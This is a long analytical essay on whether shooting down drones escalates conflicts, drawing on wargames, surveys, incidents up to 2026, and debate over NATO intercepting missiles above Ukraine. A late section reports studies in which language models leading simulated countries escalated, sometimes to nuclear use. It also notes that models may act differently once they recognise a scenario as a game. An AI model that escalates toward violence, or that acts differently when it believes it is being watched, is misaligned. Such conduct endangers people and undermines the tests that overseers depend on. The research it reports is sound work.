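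None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended military strikes. One moved later flights away from the border and asked diplomats to condemn the attack. Another threatened sanctions, planned to escort future drones with fighter jets, and warned that it would use force if Katunia attacked again. The other two sent new flights to show that the United States would not back down, and one also issued a diplomatic protest.

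All three teams that lost a crewed aircraft recommended strikes. Two chose military facilities as targets, and the third planned to attack any forces that hindered the recovery of the bodies. Two of the three teams sent troops into Katunia to retrieve the bodies, knowing this would violate its sovereignty.

The discussions support Lin-Greenberg's explanation. Members of the drone teams joked, and one officer asked, "Where do you bury the survivors?" On a team that had lost a crew, an army colonel said, "The gloves are off." But the drone teams did not treat the loss as trivial. Three of the four worried that a weak response would damage America's reputation. According to the dissertation, one of them first agreed to destroy the missile site, then settled for a show of force.

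Seven games is a very small sample, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the result. The three teams that chose strikes were the same three that had a crewed aircraft. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, that match would have occurred only once in 35 times.

A more serious flaw in the games is that the loss of a crewed aircraft always killed four people, so the teams may have been responding to the deaths and not to the type of aircraft. Lin-Greenberg therefore surveyed 158 American officers and varied what happened to the pilot. The officers chose one of five responses, ranging from no action to a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average, they preferred a milder response to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had survived.

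The dissertation gives a detailed breakdown of responses to two similar surveys, one of 78 officers and one of 1,609 members of the American public. In the scenario for both, a rival country shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft in international airspace. The table shows the percentage who chose an airstrike and the percentage who chose either an airstrike or a show of military force.

| What the United States lost | Officers: airstrike | Officers: airstrike or show of force | Public: airstrike | Public: airstrike or show of force |
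|---|---|---|---|---|
| A drone | 21 | 37 | 8 | 20 |
| A crewed aircraft, pilot rescued | 32 | 53 | 16 | 36 |
| A crewed aircraft, pilot captured | 26 | 68 | 21 | 50 |
| A crewed aircraft, pilot killed | 57 | 81 | 27 | 47 |

Each group of officers had only about 20 members, so the smaller gaps between them could be due to chance. The groups in the public survey had about 400 members each, and the gap between the lost-drone and rescued-pilot groups is too large to be due to chance. Lin-Greenberg suggests that people see an attack on a crewed aircraft as a sign that the attacker is willing to kill, even if the pilot survives. The rival was militarily weak in half of the public survey and strong in the other half. People were somewhat more willing to bomb a weak country, but the type of aircraft mattered more.

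The officers surveyed tended toward restraint when a drone was shot down, but about one in five would still have bombed the missile site. One lieutenant colonel wrote that whether the aircraft had a crew "should be immaterial to the policy response", although he thought a death would be far more tragic.

### A wider survey, and a different result in India

Horowitz, Scharre and FitzGerald (2017), in *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force*, asked a similar question outside the United States. Their 2016 survey for CNAS described an important territorial dispute in which the other side had shot down an aircraft from the respondent's country. It asked whether respondents approved of shooting down the next military plane, crewed or uncrewed, that the other side sent into the area. Among 259 members of the American public, 23 per cent approved if their country had lost a drone and 64 per cent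 if it had lost a crewed aircraft.

A separate sample of 656 people who knew more about military affairs, almost half of whom had served in the armed forces, gave very similar answers. About a sixth lived outside the United States, and their answers barely differed from the Americans'.

The 263 members of the Indian public surveyed by CNAS were much more willing than Americans to retaliate for the loss of a drone. They were somewhat more willing to retaliate for a crewed aircraft than for a drone, but that difference could have been due to chance. CNAS suggests that long experience of clashes with Pakistan over Kashmir may have made Indians more accepting of force. This explanation is only a guess, but the Indian results are a reason not to assume that American results apply to countries with active border disputes, where drone incidents are especially likely.

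Across the samples, people who had served in the military were more willing than others to retaliate when a drone was shot down, but not when a crewed aircraft was. They may have seen the attack itself as hostile, whether or not it killed anyone.

The survey also asked about sending aircraft into the disputed area and shooting down the other side's. CNAS reports that 52 per cent of the American public would send drones that had an even chance of being lost, and that support was 10 points lower for crewed aircraft. It also reports that 72 per cent would shoot down an enemy drone, but only 45 per cent a crewed enemy aircraft. *Drone Use Influences Choice to Start or Escalate Conflicts*, AFCEA's short summary of the survey, gives gaps of about 32 points for sending aircraft and 13 points for shooting them down, but does not name the sample. CNAS calls the gap for shooting "much smaller" than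 the gap for sending, which fits AFCEA's figures better than its own. Both versions show more support for sending drones than crewed aircraft, and for shooting them down, but the size of these two gaps is unclear. Both put the gap for retaliation at over 40 points.

### What the experiments leave out

Nobody played Katunia in the wargames. The teams responded to a script, so the games showed only their first response to a shoot-down. Escalation depends on how each side reacts to the other, and a mild first response could still lead to a crisis if the other side took it as permission to shoot again. Lin-Greenberg chose this format to avoid deciding the outcome of a contest between two teams himself, but he accepts that it made the games less realistic.

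Another limitation is that the participants in the games were officers and other people with military experience. Elected leaders may care more about public opinion, which in the American surveys favoured restraint when a drone was shot down. Lin-Greenberg replies that officers prepare the options leaders choose from, and he recommends repeating the games with civilian officials and people from other countries.

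In the scenario, the US drone was flying over an ally's territory with the ally's consent, so the United States was plainly the injured party. In many real incidents, the drone is over the territory of the country that shoots it down. The drone's owner is then in the wrong, or appears to be, and may stay quiet partly for that reason and partly because nobody died.

Each experiment described a single loss. Lin-Greenberg accepts that repeated attacks could provoke a stronger response, particularly from a country with few drones to spare. If the game had continued with a second shoot-down, the team that had threatened to use force if attacked again would have had to choose between carrying out its threat and looking weak.

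Another objection is that governments may send drones only on low-stakes missions, in which case the low stakes would explain the restraint, rather than the use of drones. Lin-Greenberg answers that China flies drones over disputed seas and that the United States has flown them near Russia. Although these flights involve major rivals, routine patrols are still less provocative than many other missions.

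### What happened after real incidents

| Incident | Whose drone | Armed? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey, October 2015 | Russian, according to American officials | no known weapon | Russia denied losing a drone and took no visible action |
| Near the Strait of Hormuz, June 2019 | US Navy | no | the United States cancelled airstrikes and carried out a cyberattack |
| Black Sea, March 2023 | US Air Force | able to carry missiles, but on a surveillance flight | protests, then more flights |
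| Pyongyang, October 2024 | South Korean, according to North Korea | no, it dropped leaflets | threats and an artillery alert, but no attack |
| Poland, September 2025 | Russian | mostly unarmed decoys, judging by the wreckage | emergency NATO consultations and stronger air defences |
| Lithuania, September 2026 | probably Russian | yes, according to officials | a meeting of the state defence council |

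The best-known comparison between shooting down a drone and shooting down a crewed aircraft comes from Turkey. A month after shooting down the drone near its border with Syria, Turkey shot down a Russian Su-24 bomber, and Syrian rebels killed one of its crew as he parachuted down. Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and a supply convoy in Syria, deployed a warship with long-range air defences, imposed sanctions and took steps to halt tourism to Turkey, as the dissertation recounts. The comparison is unusually close because both incidents involved the same two countries and the same border. But besides carrying a crew, the bomber was larger, more valuable and part of Russia's air campaign in Syria, and Russia could not deny having lost it. Russia still did not attack Turkey itself, so even the loss of a crewed aircraft does not necessarily lead to war.

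The United States came close to striking Iran in 2019 after Iran shot down an American surveillance drone that had cost about $130 million. President Trump approved airstrikes but called them off shortly before they were due, saying that the expected deaths of about 150 people were out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Lin-Greenberg notes that he also said a person on board "would have made a big, big difference". The case supports the theory, because the absence of a crew was one of his stated reasons for stopping. But the decision depended on one man, whose forces were already preparing to strike. An Iranian commander said afterwards that a crewed American plane had been flying nearby and that Iran had chosen not to shoot at it.

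The Black Sea incident was a collision rather than a shoot-down. Russian fighters dumped fuel on an American Reaper, and one of them struck its propeller, so the crew on the ground had to bring it down in the sea. Russia denied any contact. The United States released the video, summoned the Russian ambassador and kept flying over the region. In April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with a crewed American surveillance plane near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 Americans for eleven days while the two governments negotiated over an apology. The Reaper had no one aboard, so the United States and Russia had no crew's release to negotiate.

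The Pyongyang flights fit Lin-Greenberg's theory less well. North Korea displayed the wreckage of a drone that it said had come from the South, warned that another flight would amount to a declaration of war, and ordered artillery units to be ready to fire, but it did not attack. In November 2025 South Korean prosecutors charged the former president, Yoon Suk Yeol, over the flights, alleging that he had wanted to provoke the North to create a pretext for martial law. Yoon denied wrongdoing. The theory explains how drones help leaders who want to avoid a wider conflict, but if the prosecutors are right, Yoon chose drones because he wanted a confrontation.

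In September 2025, around 20 Russian drones entered Poland, and Polish and Dutch jets shot down several. Poland called for consultations with its NATO allies, and Russia denied that it had meant to attack Poland. Later that month, three Russian fighter jets entered Estonian airspace. NATO intercepted them without trying to shoot them down, according to MIT News. The different responses fit the theory, but the cases are not exactly comparable, because a drone on a preprogrammed course cannot respond to an escort as a pilot can.

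The clearest recent example of a shoot-down of an armed drone is in Lithuania. *NATO jets down drone in Lithuanian airspace* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Italian jets brought the drone down early on 15 September. *NATO Fighter Jets Shoot Down Drone In Lithuanian Airspace* (Weeks, 2026) cites officials who said it was armed and had entered from Belarus. President Gitanas Nausėda said it was most likely a Russian drone that Ukrainian jamming had diverted (*Drone Downed in Lithuania Was Russian and Likely Aimed at Ukraine*, The Moscow Times, 2026). If so, Russia had little reason to retaliate, since it had already sent the drone to be destroyed. No fighting between NATO and Russia followed the shoot-down over Romania in July 2026 either.

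Several of the other drones NATO has destroyed over the Baltic states were stray Ukrainian ones, according to The Straits Times' *NATO fighter shoots down drone in Lithuania* (2026). Ukraine depends on NATO countries for weapons and was unlikely to retaliate, so these cases provide almost no evidence of how a hostile owner would respond.

The incidents therefore agree with the experiments, but they are weaker evidence than they look. Governments had many reasons to avoid a war with Russia, the United States or NATO, whether or not the aircraft had a crew. The record also omits any shootdown that both sides agreed to keep secret.

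### Cheap incidents may become frequent

If people expect a drone's owner to do little about losing it, they have less reason to hold their fire. Lin-Greenberg tested this with another survey in the dissertation. Respondents read that an armed aircraft was approaching a coalition base in the Middle East and ignoring radio calls. Of 39 officers told it was an Iranian Shahed 129 drone, 51 per cent would have shot it down, compared with 10 per cent of another 39 told it was a crewed Su-25 attack jet. Among 303 members of the public, the figures were 36 and 9 per cent.

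The officers also interpreted the same behaviour differently depending on the aircraft. Those facing the drone more often gave its hostile intent, or the need to defend against it, as their reason. In the matching wargame, teams facing the Su-25 asked whether the pilot was lost, wanted to defect or had a broken radio. Teams facing an armed drone spent less time considering innocent explanations and gave it fewer chances to leave. Part of the difference was practical, because warning shots don't work on an aircraft with nobody on board. But a drone can also stray for innocent reasons, such as a fault or jamming.

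Pakistan behaved similarly in June 2017, when it shot down an Iranian drone that had crossed the border, although it had not fired on the crewed Iranian aircraft that had crossed earlier. Iran made no public comment.

Governments may also send drones more often because they lose so little when one is shot down. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when one does not bear the full consequences. Lin-Greenberg (2019), in *Game of Drones*, gives the example of China's drone flights near islands in the East China Sea that both China and Japan claim. The flights challenge Japan without risking the capture of a Chinese pilot. A drone may also signal less commitment than a crewed aircraft because the government sending it risks no lives. One wargame team planned to send a crewed plane alongside a drone partly because it thought the enemy would be more reluctant to shoot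 at people.

Making each incident less dangerous therefore may not reduce the total danger. In an invented example, a country loses four crewed aircraft in ten years, and each loss has a 5 per cent chance of starting a wider conflict. The chance of at least one such conflict is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 per cent. If the country sends drones instead, and each loss carries only a 0.5 per cent chance, the total risk is about 18 per cent with 40 losses and 39 per cent with 100. Drones reduce the total danger only if they reduce the danger of each incident by more than they increase the number of incidents.

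The calculation also treats every incident as independent. Rivals might come to see lost drones as routine, which would make later incidents safer, or anger might build until a leader felt unable to ignore another loss. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger.

In *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg (2025) accepts that drones make the use of force more frequent but argues that the resulting conflicts are less likely to grow. He describes drone operations as new rungs on the escalation ladder between a protest and an attack by crewed forces. The book adds case studies of American reconnaissance during the Cold War and of Israeli operations. Its publisher says the findings "conclusively prove" that drones are far less destabilising than people commonly argue, but Lin-Greenberg told MIT News that many questions remain, and he writes in the book that drones do not prevent war.

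Lin-Greenberg argues that drones make incidents more frequent but less escalatory. In a critical review, Amer Alnajar of Kennesaw State University objects that he never judges what this means for total violence. The book bases policy advice about whole conflicts on evidence about individual incidents. Alnajar also notes Lin-Greenberg's concession that drones can narrow the range of peace settlements that rivals might accept. Three pages later, Lin-Greenberg suggests reconsidering limits on drone exports but does not list this effect among his caveats. The book's systematic case studies end in May 2022, before Russia's mass use of long-range drones against Ukrainian cities.

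The criticism is fair, because even a perfect experiment on a single shoot-down could not show how many shoot-downs there will be. But the criticism does not refute the narrower finding that people retaliate less when the aircraft shot down has no crew.

Counts of actual incidents are hard to interpret. Most of this year's rise in Russian drones over Romania probably comes from the growth of Russia's attacks on nearby Ukrainian ports, so the rise does not show that Russia sends drones into Romania because it expects no punishment. An arms race can also increase the number of incidents without any shoot-down. North Korean drone flights across the border led South Korea to buy more drones of its own, while Kim Jong Un ordered mass production of attack drones in November 2024 (The Diplomat, 2025).

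Shooting down a drone does not always lead to more flights. In September 2022 Taiwanese troops shot down a civilian drone near Kinmen, a group of Taiwanese islands just off the Chinese city of Xiamen. Xiamen soon banned drones for ten days and tightened its controls on civilian drones. 9DASHLINE's *Grey-zone drones* reports that sightings over Kinmen have largely stopped since then, although Chinese military drone flights elsewhere around Taiwan have increased. The Chinese authorities could restrict hobbyists when they wanted to, but they had a use for the military flights.

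### Do the findings apply to explosive drones?

Lin-Greenberg's experiments cover only parts of a confrontation over an explosive drone. They show how Americans respond after losing an unarmed drone and how readily they would fire at an armed one, but not what a government does after losing an armed drone or what the defender does after shooting one down.

The owner of an explosive drone probably has even less reason to retaliate than the owner of a surveillance drone. A one-way drone is meant to be destroyed, and a Shahed costs a tiny fraction of what the aircraft that Iran shot down in 2019 did. A government that complained about the loss would also have to explain why its explosives were over another country.

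The greater danger is that the defender will retaliate. Destroying a surveillance drone stops someone from spying, but a country that destroys an explosive drone may believe it has just survived an attack. It will still have that grievance after stopping the drone, and the obvious target for retaliation is the site where the next one would be launched.

In February 2018, wider fighting followed after an Israeli helicopter destroyed an Iranian drone that had entered Israel from Syria. Israel later said the drone had been carrying explosives. Iran did not retaliate for its loss, but Israel bombed the drone's control vehicle at a Syrian airbase, and Syrian air defences then shot down one of the Israeli jets. Both crew members survived. Israel responded by destroying a large part of Syria's air defences, more than half according to the reports that Alnajar cites. The loss of the jet led to a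 much stronger response than the loss of the drone, as Lin-Greenberg's theory predicts. Yet the fighting began with a drone, and Israel, the defender, escalated first. Israel and Syria were also old enemies with no peace treaty, so the same sequence would be less likely between countries with calmer relations.

CSIS's *Unmanned Aerial Systems' Influences on Conflict Escalation Dynamics* examines whether the victim of a strike regards it differently if the aircraft has no crew. In it, Lin-Greenberg argues that a drone attack offends the target country's honour less and so is less likely to provoke an aggressive response. That is plausible for a strike on an empty radar site, but much less convincing when people die, because their families and voters have little reason to care whether the pilot was on board. The result may then depend on the few seconds in which a jet tries to intercept an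 armed drone. If the jet destroys it over a field, the episode can remain a diplomatic incident, but if the jet misses, the drone could kill a family.

Uncertainty about who sent an explosive drone, and why, can help keep an incident small. Nausėda's explanation gave Lithuania a reason not to treat the armed drone in September as an attack, though Jačauskas reports in *Politikai kelia klausimų, ar „Gerbera“ tikrai nebuvo rusų provokacija* that some Lithuanian politicians doubted it had strayed by accident. A month later another explosive drone flew in from Poland and crashed in northern Lithuania. The prime minister said it was probably a Ukrainian drone that had lost contact during an attack, according to Daily Baltic's *Sinkevičius says drone that crashed in Lithuania carried explosives* (2026). A government that assumed every armed drone was Russian would probably have blamed the wrong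 country. But if governments routinely accept jamming as an excuse, Russia could deliberately send an armed drone across the border to test the defences and then blame jamming.

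## How do the escalation risks differ in wartime?

When two states are already at war, shooting down a drone rarely escalates the war, because each side expects the other to try. Escalation is more likely if an outside country shoots down the drone, if a defender attacks the place the drone came from, or if cheap drones damage a nuclear power's strategic forces. Automated weapons could also respond to each other before leaders understand what has happened, but most of the evidence for this risk comes from games and simulations.

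### Enemy drones as lawful targets

In an armed conflict, an enemy's military drone is a military objective, so soldiers may destroy it without warning, even if it is only watching them or flying home. They still have to consider who the falling debris might hit. A farmer's drone is protected as a civilian object unless someone uses it for military purposes.

Ukraine destroys Russian drones every day. *A war of drones* reports that Ukraine's interceptor drones flew nearly 55 per cent more sorties in March 2026 than in February. Lin-Greenberg's theory that governments show restraint after losing a drone explains little in this war, because neither side needs a new reason to attack.

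Under the 1907 Hague Convention on neutrality, a neutral state does not commit a hostile act when it resists a violation of its neutrality, even by force. Poland can therefore shoot down a Russian drone over its own territory without joining the war in Ukraine. It is much less clear whether Poland could do the same on the Ukrainian side of the border.

### May NATO members intercept over Ukraine?

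On 20 November 2026, during one of Russia's largest attacks on Ukraine, three Kh-101 cruise missiles came down in eastern Poland. Nobody was hurt. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Rubio says Poland could shoot down Russian missiles over Ukraine* (2026) reports that a Swedish pilot had NATO's permission to shoot one down but could not identify it in bad weather. Poland's justice minister, Waldemar Żurek, called the incident deliberate and said he believed Russia was testing how Poland and NATO would react.

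Poland then asked its allies to consider intercepting such weapons before they crossed the border. According to Chatham House's *Ukraine needs help against Russian missiles now* (2026), Poland had already authorised its own forces in late 2025 to shoot down drones and missiles over Ukraine if they were heading for Poland. Foreign minister Radosław Sikorski argues that the right to self-defence allows this.

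The military case for intercepting missiles over Ukraine is mostly that it gives defenders more time. A cruise missile flying at 720 km/h covers 12 km a minute, so engaging it 60 km beyond the Polish border would give them five more minutes. The debris would also fall outside Poland, though it could land on Ukrainian villages instead. But cruise missiles can change course, so the farther one is from Poland, the harder it is to know that it is headed there.

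According to dpa-AFX's *NATO* (2026), opponents argue that a limited defence of Poland could draw NATO into a wider role in Ukraine's air defence, since nobody can always tell whether a missile is heading for NATO territory. Some supporters want that wider role. CEPA's *NATO should just shoot down Russia's missiles* calls for European air defences based in NATO countries to protect western Ukraine. Only Ukraine's government formally backs a similar plan called Skyshield, according to Chatham House.

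NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, said on 1 December that the allies had no consensus on shooting down drones or missiles over Ukraine. Stan (2026) reported in *„Fără consens”. Rutte recunoaște eșecul țărilor NATO* that their foreign ministers failed to agree the next day. The Moscow radio station Govorit Moskva reported that Rutte did not confirm that Poland could act without the other allies' consent.

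US Secretary of State Marco Rubio supported Poland's position. He said that a country has the right to shoot down a missile launched at it, and that Poland would probably have to coordinate with Kyiv if it fired over Ukraine. He did not see why this would be controversial. At the same meeting he warned that a longer war was more likely to spread beyond Ukraine, according to CBS News' *U.S. warns Russia's war in Ukraine could "metastasize"* (2026). The two statements are compatible, but they leave Poland to judge how much risk to take.

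The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called interception over Ukraine a very confrontational step that would force Russia to take "symmetrical" action, Xinhua reported on 3 December. He did not explain what that meant, but said Russia was closely tracking Ukrainian drones that flew through European airspace. A symmetrical response could mean firing at those drones over a NATO country. The threat may also be a bluff, since dividing the allies would help Russia even if it never acted.

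The collective defence promise in NATO's treaty covers attacks on members' territory in Europe and on their aircraft above it. It would not cover a Polish jet that Russia shot down over Ukraine, but it would cover a Russian strike on the jet's base in Poland. Poland could reduce the risk of losing a jet over Ukraine by firing from its own side of the border.

The allies have already seen a false report of an interception spread. On 25 April 2026, British Typhoon jets based in Romania made radar contact with a target over Ukraine, 1.5 km from the port of Reni. Romania's defence ministry said the pilots had permission to engage and then mentioned explosions near Reni. News organisations around the world took this to mean that NATO had shot down a Russian drone over Ukraine for the first time, as IntelliNews' *Nato scrambles RAF jets over Russia drone swarm* recounts. The pilots had not fired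 or entered Ukrainian airspace, according to the corrections in UK Defence Journal's *British fighter jets shoot down Russian drones over Ukraine* (2026). If Russia had retaliated at once, it would have been responding to a shootdown that never happened.

### When does helping make a state a party to the war?

No treaty lists the kinds of help that turn a supporter into a party to an armed conflict. *Identifying co-parties to armed conflict in international law* (Wentker, Jackson and Hill-Cawthorne, 2024) derives two criteria from the law of war and from what states have done in past conflicts. The help must be directly related to the hostilities, and the supporter must cooperate or coordinate with a party against a common enemy. Wentker's *At war?* states the second criterion more strictly, requiring coordination close enough to involve the supporter in decisions about joint operations.

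Whether Poland is a party to the conflict depends on Poland's own conduct, not on what Russia calls it. A state can become a party without fighting. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the United States regarded Kuwait and Qatar as parties on its side because, among other things, American forces attacked from their territory. But many European countries also let the coalition use their territory, and others did not consider them parties.

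The table applies these criteria to four things Poland might do.

| Poland's action | Likely justification for using force | Would Poland join the war between Russia and Ukraine? |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy a missile over Poland | defence of its own airspace | no |
| Destroy a missile over Ukraine that is heading for Poland | self-defence, with Ukraine's permission to fire there | unclear |
| Destroy a missile over Ukraine that is heading for Kyiv | collective self-defence at Ukraine's request | probably, if the two countries run the defence together |
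| Attack a launch site in Russia | collective self-defence, or its own after an armed attack | yes, if it coordinates the attack with Ukraine; otherwise it starts a separate conflict with Russia |

The missile heading for Poland is the hard case. Asking Ukraine for permission to fire, as Rubio suggested, is not the same as planning operations together, but permission alone would not make an interception safe, because Ukraine's own jets and missiles would be in the same sky. The more closely Poland and Ukraine shared radar data and divided up targets, the stronger Russia's argument would be that Poland had joined the war.

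Becoming a party to the war is not unlawful in itself. Wentker and colleagues stress that its lawfulness depends mainly on the UN Charter, which allows Poland to help Ukraine defend itself. Joining the war would make Polish forces lawful targets under the law of war, but a Russian attack on them would still be part of an illegal war of aggression. A government can also suffer retaliation without becoming a party, because what Moscow believes might matter more than the government's legal status.

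Drones from the war also reach NATO countries that stay out of Ukrainian airspace. On 16 August 2026, a Spanish jet shot down an attack drone over Romania that had entered from Moldova, according to *Spanish EF-18 shoots down attack UAV over Romania* (Fiorenza, 2026). Russian jamming has also diverted Ukrainian drones into NATO countries. Just Security concludes that Russia's legal responsibility for these diversions depends largely on whether it intended them.

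### Attacking launch sites and factories

Destroying a drone's launch site or factory may stop many more attacks than shooting down one drone, but it carries more risk of escalation because it usually kills people and often means striking deep inside the other country.

Russia and Ukraine have long accepted that risk. On 1 July 2025 Ukrainian drones hit the Kupol plant, which makes air-defence systems and drones in Izhevsk, more than 1,000 km from Ukraine. Russian officials reported three deaths and dozens of injuries. A weapons factory is a lawful target, but its civilian workers are not, so the rule of proportionality applies. The military advantage of such a strike can be short-lived. Ukraine has repeatedly attacked Russia's Alabuga site, yet *A war of drones* reports that new drone-assembly buildings there added 340 hectares in a year.

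A strike on launch sites changes a conflict much more when the side carrying it out had been holding back. From October 2023, Iranian-backed militias attacked American troops in Iraq and Syria more than 150 times, and the United States replied with a few limited strikes. On 28 January 2024, a drone killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, a base in Jordan. Five days later, the United States hit more than 85 targets at seven sites in Iraq and Syria, including command centres and drone storage sites.

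The Tower 22 case supports both sides of the argument about striking back. The American response was far larger than the responses to earlier drones that missed or were shot down. But it did not lead to a war with Iran at the time, and militia attacks on American troops fell sharply. The strikes may not fully explain that drop, because three days before they began, the main militia had announced that it was suspending its attacks.

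A CNAS commentary (2026) argues that NATO would strengthen deterrence if it credibly threatened to attack those launching missiles ("shoot the archer") as well as intercept the missiles. The argument is about ballistic missiles, which are hard to stop and use up scarce interceptors, but it also applies to drones launched in the hundreds. Chatham House prefers that European countries help Ukraine disrupt Russian missile production. Ukraine, which is already at war, would then carry out the attacks.

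Threatening launch sites can also make a crisis less stable. If a commander expects to lose his launchers, he has a reason to use them first. That pressure should be weaker for small drones than for large missiles, because crews can launch drones from trucks and spread them over many places, and losing a few does little harm. The pressure is stronger when the weapons at risk are rare and cannot be replaced.

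### Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, launched small drones from trucks near several Russian airbases. One base, Belaya in Siberia, is more than 4,000 km from Ukraine. Zelenskyy said the SBU used 117 drones. The main targets were Tu-95 and Tu-22M3 bombers, which Russia uses to launch missiles at Ukraine and no longer builds.

The SBU claimed to have hit 41 aircraft and put the damage at about $7 billion. American officials told Reuters that the attack hit up to 20 aircraft and destroyed around 10, and independent analysts using satellite images counted roughly a dozen destroyed or badly damaged. Russia's defence ministry admitted only that several aircraft had caught fire, and a deputy foreign minister later said they were damaged rather than destroyed. The lower estimates are better supported, but even ten bombers were worth far more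 than the drones, which cost perhaps a few thousand dollars each.

Some of these bombers can also carry nuclear weapons. Under its published nuclear doctrine, Russia may consider using nuclear weapons if an enemy attack on critical military sites disrupts its nuclear forces' ability to respond. Keith Kellogg, President Trump's envoy for Ukraine at the time, warned that attacking part of a country's nuclear forces raises the risk because "you don't know what the other side is going to do".

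Others thought the nuclear risk was low. Russia's submarines and land-based missiles carry most of its long-range warheads, so losing ten bombers did not threaten its ability to retaliate. Russia had also been using the bombers in a conventional war. If Ukraine could not strike nuclear-capable aircraft, Russia could have used them to attack Ukrainian cities without risk of losing them.

Russia did not use nuclear weapons. On 6 June it launched more than 400 drones and over 40 missiles at Ukraine and described the attack as retaliation. Russia had carried out raids of similar size before the attack on its bombers, so it is hard to tell how much the retaliation added.

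Ukraine's drone attacks on Russia's early-warning radars in May 2024 were arguably more dangerous than its 2025 drone attack on Russia's bombers, although they caused less damage. The radars watch for incoming nuclear missiles. A government that loses some of them may fear that an enemy is preparing a nuclear strike, and it would have less information to check this. A surprise drone attack on bombers could cause the same fear in a crisis between two nuclear powers. Russia knew in 2025 that Ukraine had no nuclear weapons, so its restraint then is limited evidence of how it would respond if it suspected the United States.

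### Machines that react faster than leaders

Suppose two hostile countries, A and B, use automated defences, and their commanders have authorised the software to return fire. A drone from Country A turns towards a radar station in Country B, whose defences destroy it within five seconds. Country A's software locates the launcher and sends a loitering munition, which kills the launcher's crew two minutes later. Country B's system then traces the munition and attacks the people who launched it. If a head of government needs 20 minutes to gather advisers, people on both sides will have died before the meeting starts, and each country will have records showing that it was only responding to the other.

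The exchange in this example escalated without anyone letting a machine decide to start a war. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that escalation can emerge from the interaction of automated systems, human decisions, incomplete information and pressure to respond. The dangerous choice was to authorise automatic return fire against people. If the software could only shoot down drones, the exchange would have ended with the first drone.

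*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) compares this escalation risk to a stock-market flash crash. On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed within minutes as trading programs reacted to one another. Prices began to recover after an exchange halted trading in an important futures contract for five seconds. Warring countries have no equivalent authority to pause both sides, so they would have to build delays into their own systems and trust the enemy not to exploit the delays.

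In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Wong and colleagues at the research organisation RAND described a wargame set during a future confrontation in East Asia, where the United States, China and other countries had widely deployed autonomous systems. Players acted for the governments and could choose how much autonomy to give their forces. Some chose more autonomy to signal resolve. The speed of the systems led to escalation that the players had not intended.

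This was a single game about technology that did not exist, and people had to decide what the imaginary machines would do. The same players did not play a comparison game with only crewed forces, so the game cannot show how much of the escalation came from autonomy. It is useful mainly for revealing a plausible problem, which is that a player who hands control to software as a threat also gives up some of the ability to de-escalate.

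Later experiments have tested real software as an adviser or decision-maker, not as a weapon. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, who had five language models lead countries in simulated crises. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action, although peaceful actions were more common. Kenneth Payne of King's College London used newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of his 21 simulated crises.

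Neither study shows that AI would escalate more than people in the same position. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) made that comparison by giving a fictional crisis between the United States and China to 214 national security experts and to language models. The experts' and models' choices were broadly similar but differed on some actions. All these models are now out of date, and models may behave differently in a real crisis than in one they can identify as a game.

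Automated weapons are not publicly known to have widened a war by reacting to each other. In Ukraine, people still choose most targets, and an exchange between two drones over a trench changes little in a war of that size. The danger is greater where a small clash could become a large one. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) points to proxy wars, in which an autonomous weapon might mistakenly attack a great power's forces. It rates this route as only "somewhat likely" to raise the risk of a great-power conflict, partly because AI may also help governments manage crises.

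### India and Pakistan, May 2025

The fighting between India and Pakistan was the first between two nuclear-armed states in which both used large numbers of drones. It began after gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, in Indian-administered Kashmir on 22 April 2025. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement.

| Date in May | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7 | India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir, and Pakistan shot down Indian fighter jets |
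| 8 | India used drones against air-defence radars, including one in Lahore |
| 8–9 | India said Pakistan sent 300 to 400 drones to 36 places overnight |
| 10 | India hit Pakistani airbases with missiles, Pakistan struck Indian bases, and the two sides agreed a ceasefire |

Drones arguably gave both governments a limited option. After the air battle on 7 May, each could respond without sending more pilots over the border, and leaders could show the public that they were acting. The drones seem to have killed fewer people than the missiles and artillery did. This fits Lin-Greenberg's description of drone operations as extra rungs on the escalation ladder.

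But the intermediate options that drones provided did not stop the conflict from escalating. India's attacks on radars weakened the defences that protected Pakistan's airbases, which made India's missile strikes of 10 May easier. India also cited Pakistan's drone flights as a reason to strike back. One of the bases it hit, Nur Khan, is close to the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Many of Pakistan's drones were reportedly unarmed and may have been sent to locate Indian defences, but the defenders could not be sure of that at night.

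Drones did not start this conflict, and no one can know whether the two countries would have stopped sooner or fired missiles earlier without them. The order of events suggests that drones delayed worse violence by about two days, but neither side found a way to stop in that time. American and other foreign diplomats pressed both governments to accept the ceasefire, which makes it even harder to judge how drones affected the ending.

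### The war with Iran

Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024 is better evidence that drones can keep a response limited. Iran launched about 170 drones along with cruise and ballistic missiles. The drones took hours to arrive, and Israel, the United States, Britain, France and Jordan shot down nearly all of them, many over neighbouring countries. Israel replied with a small strike near Isfahan, and the exchange stopped. Iran did not attack the countries that had helped Israel. This supports Poland's case for interception, although Iran had no nuclear weapons to threaten those countries with.

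The 2026 war began differently, with a large bombing campaign by the United States and Israel on 28 February. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at Gulf states that hosted American forces, and on 1 March an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers in Kuwait. Drones added to a war that was already intense, rather than serving as a cautious first step for either side. Along with its missiles, they also helped Iran spread the war to more countries.

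Britain did not join the opening strikes, but it soon began defending its allies. The Royal Air Force reported that its Typhoons had shot down drones threatening Qatar's airspace. Britain also let American forces use its bases to attack Iranian missile launchers and stores, and described this as collective self-defence. At about the same time, a drone hit the British airbase at Akrotiri in Cyprus.

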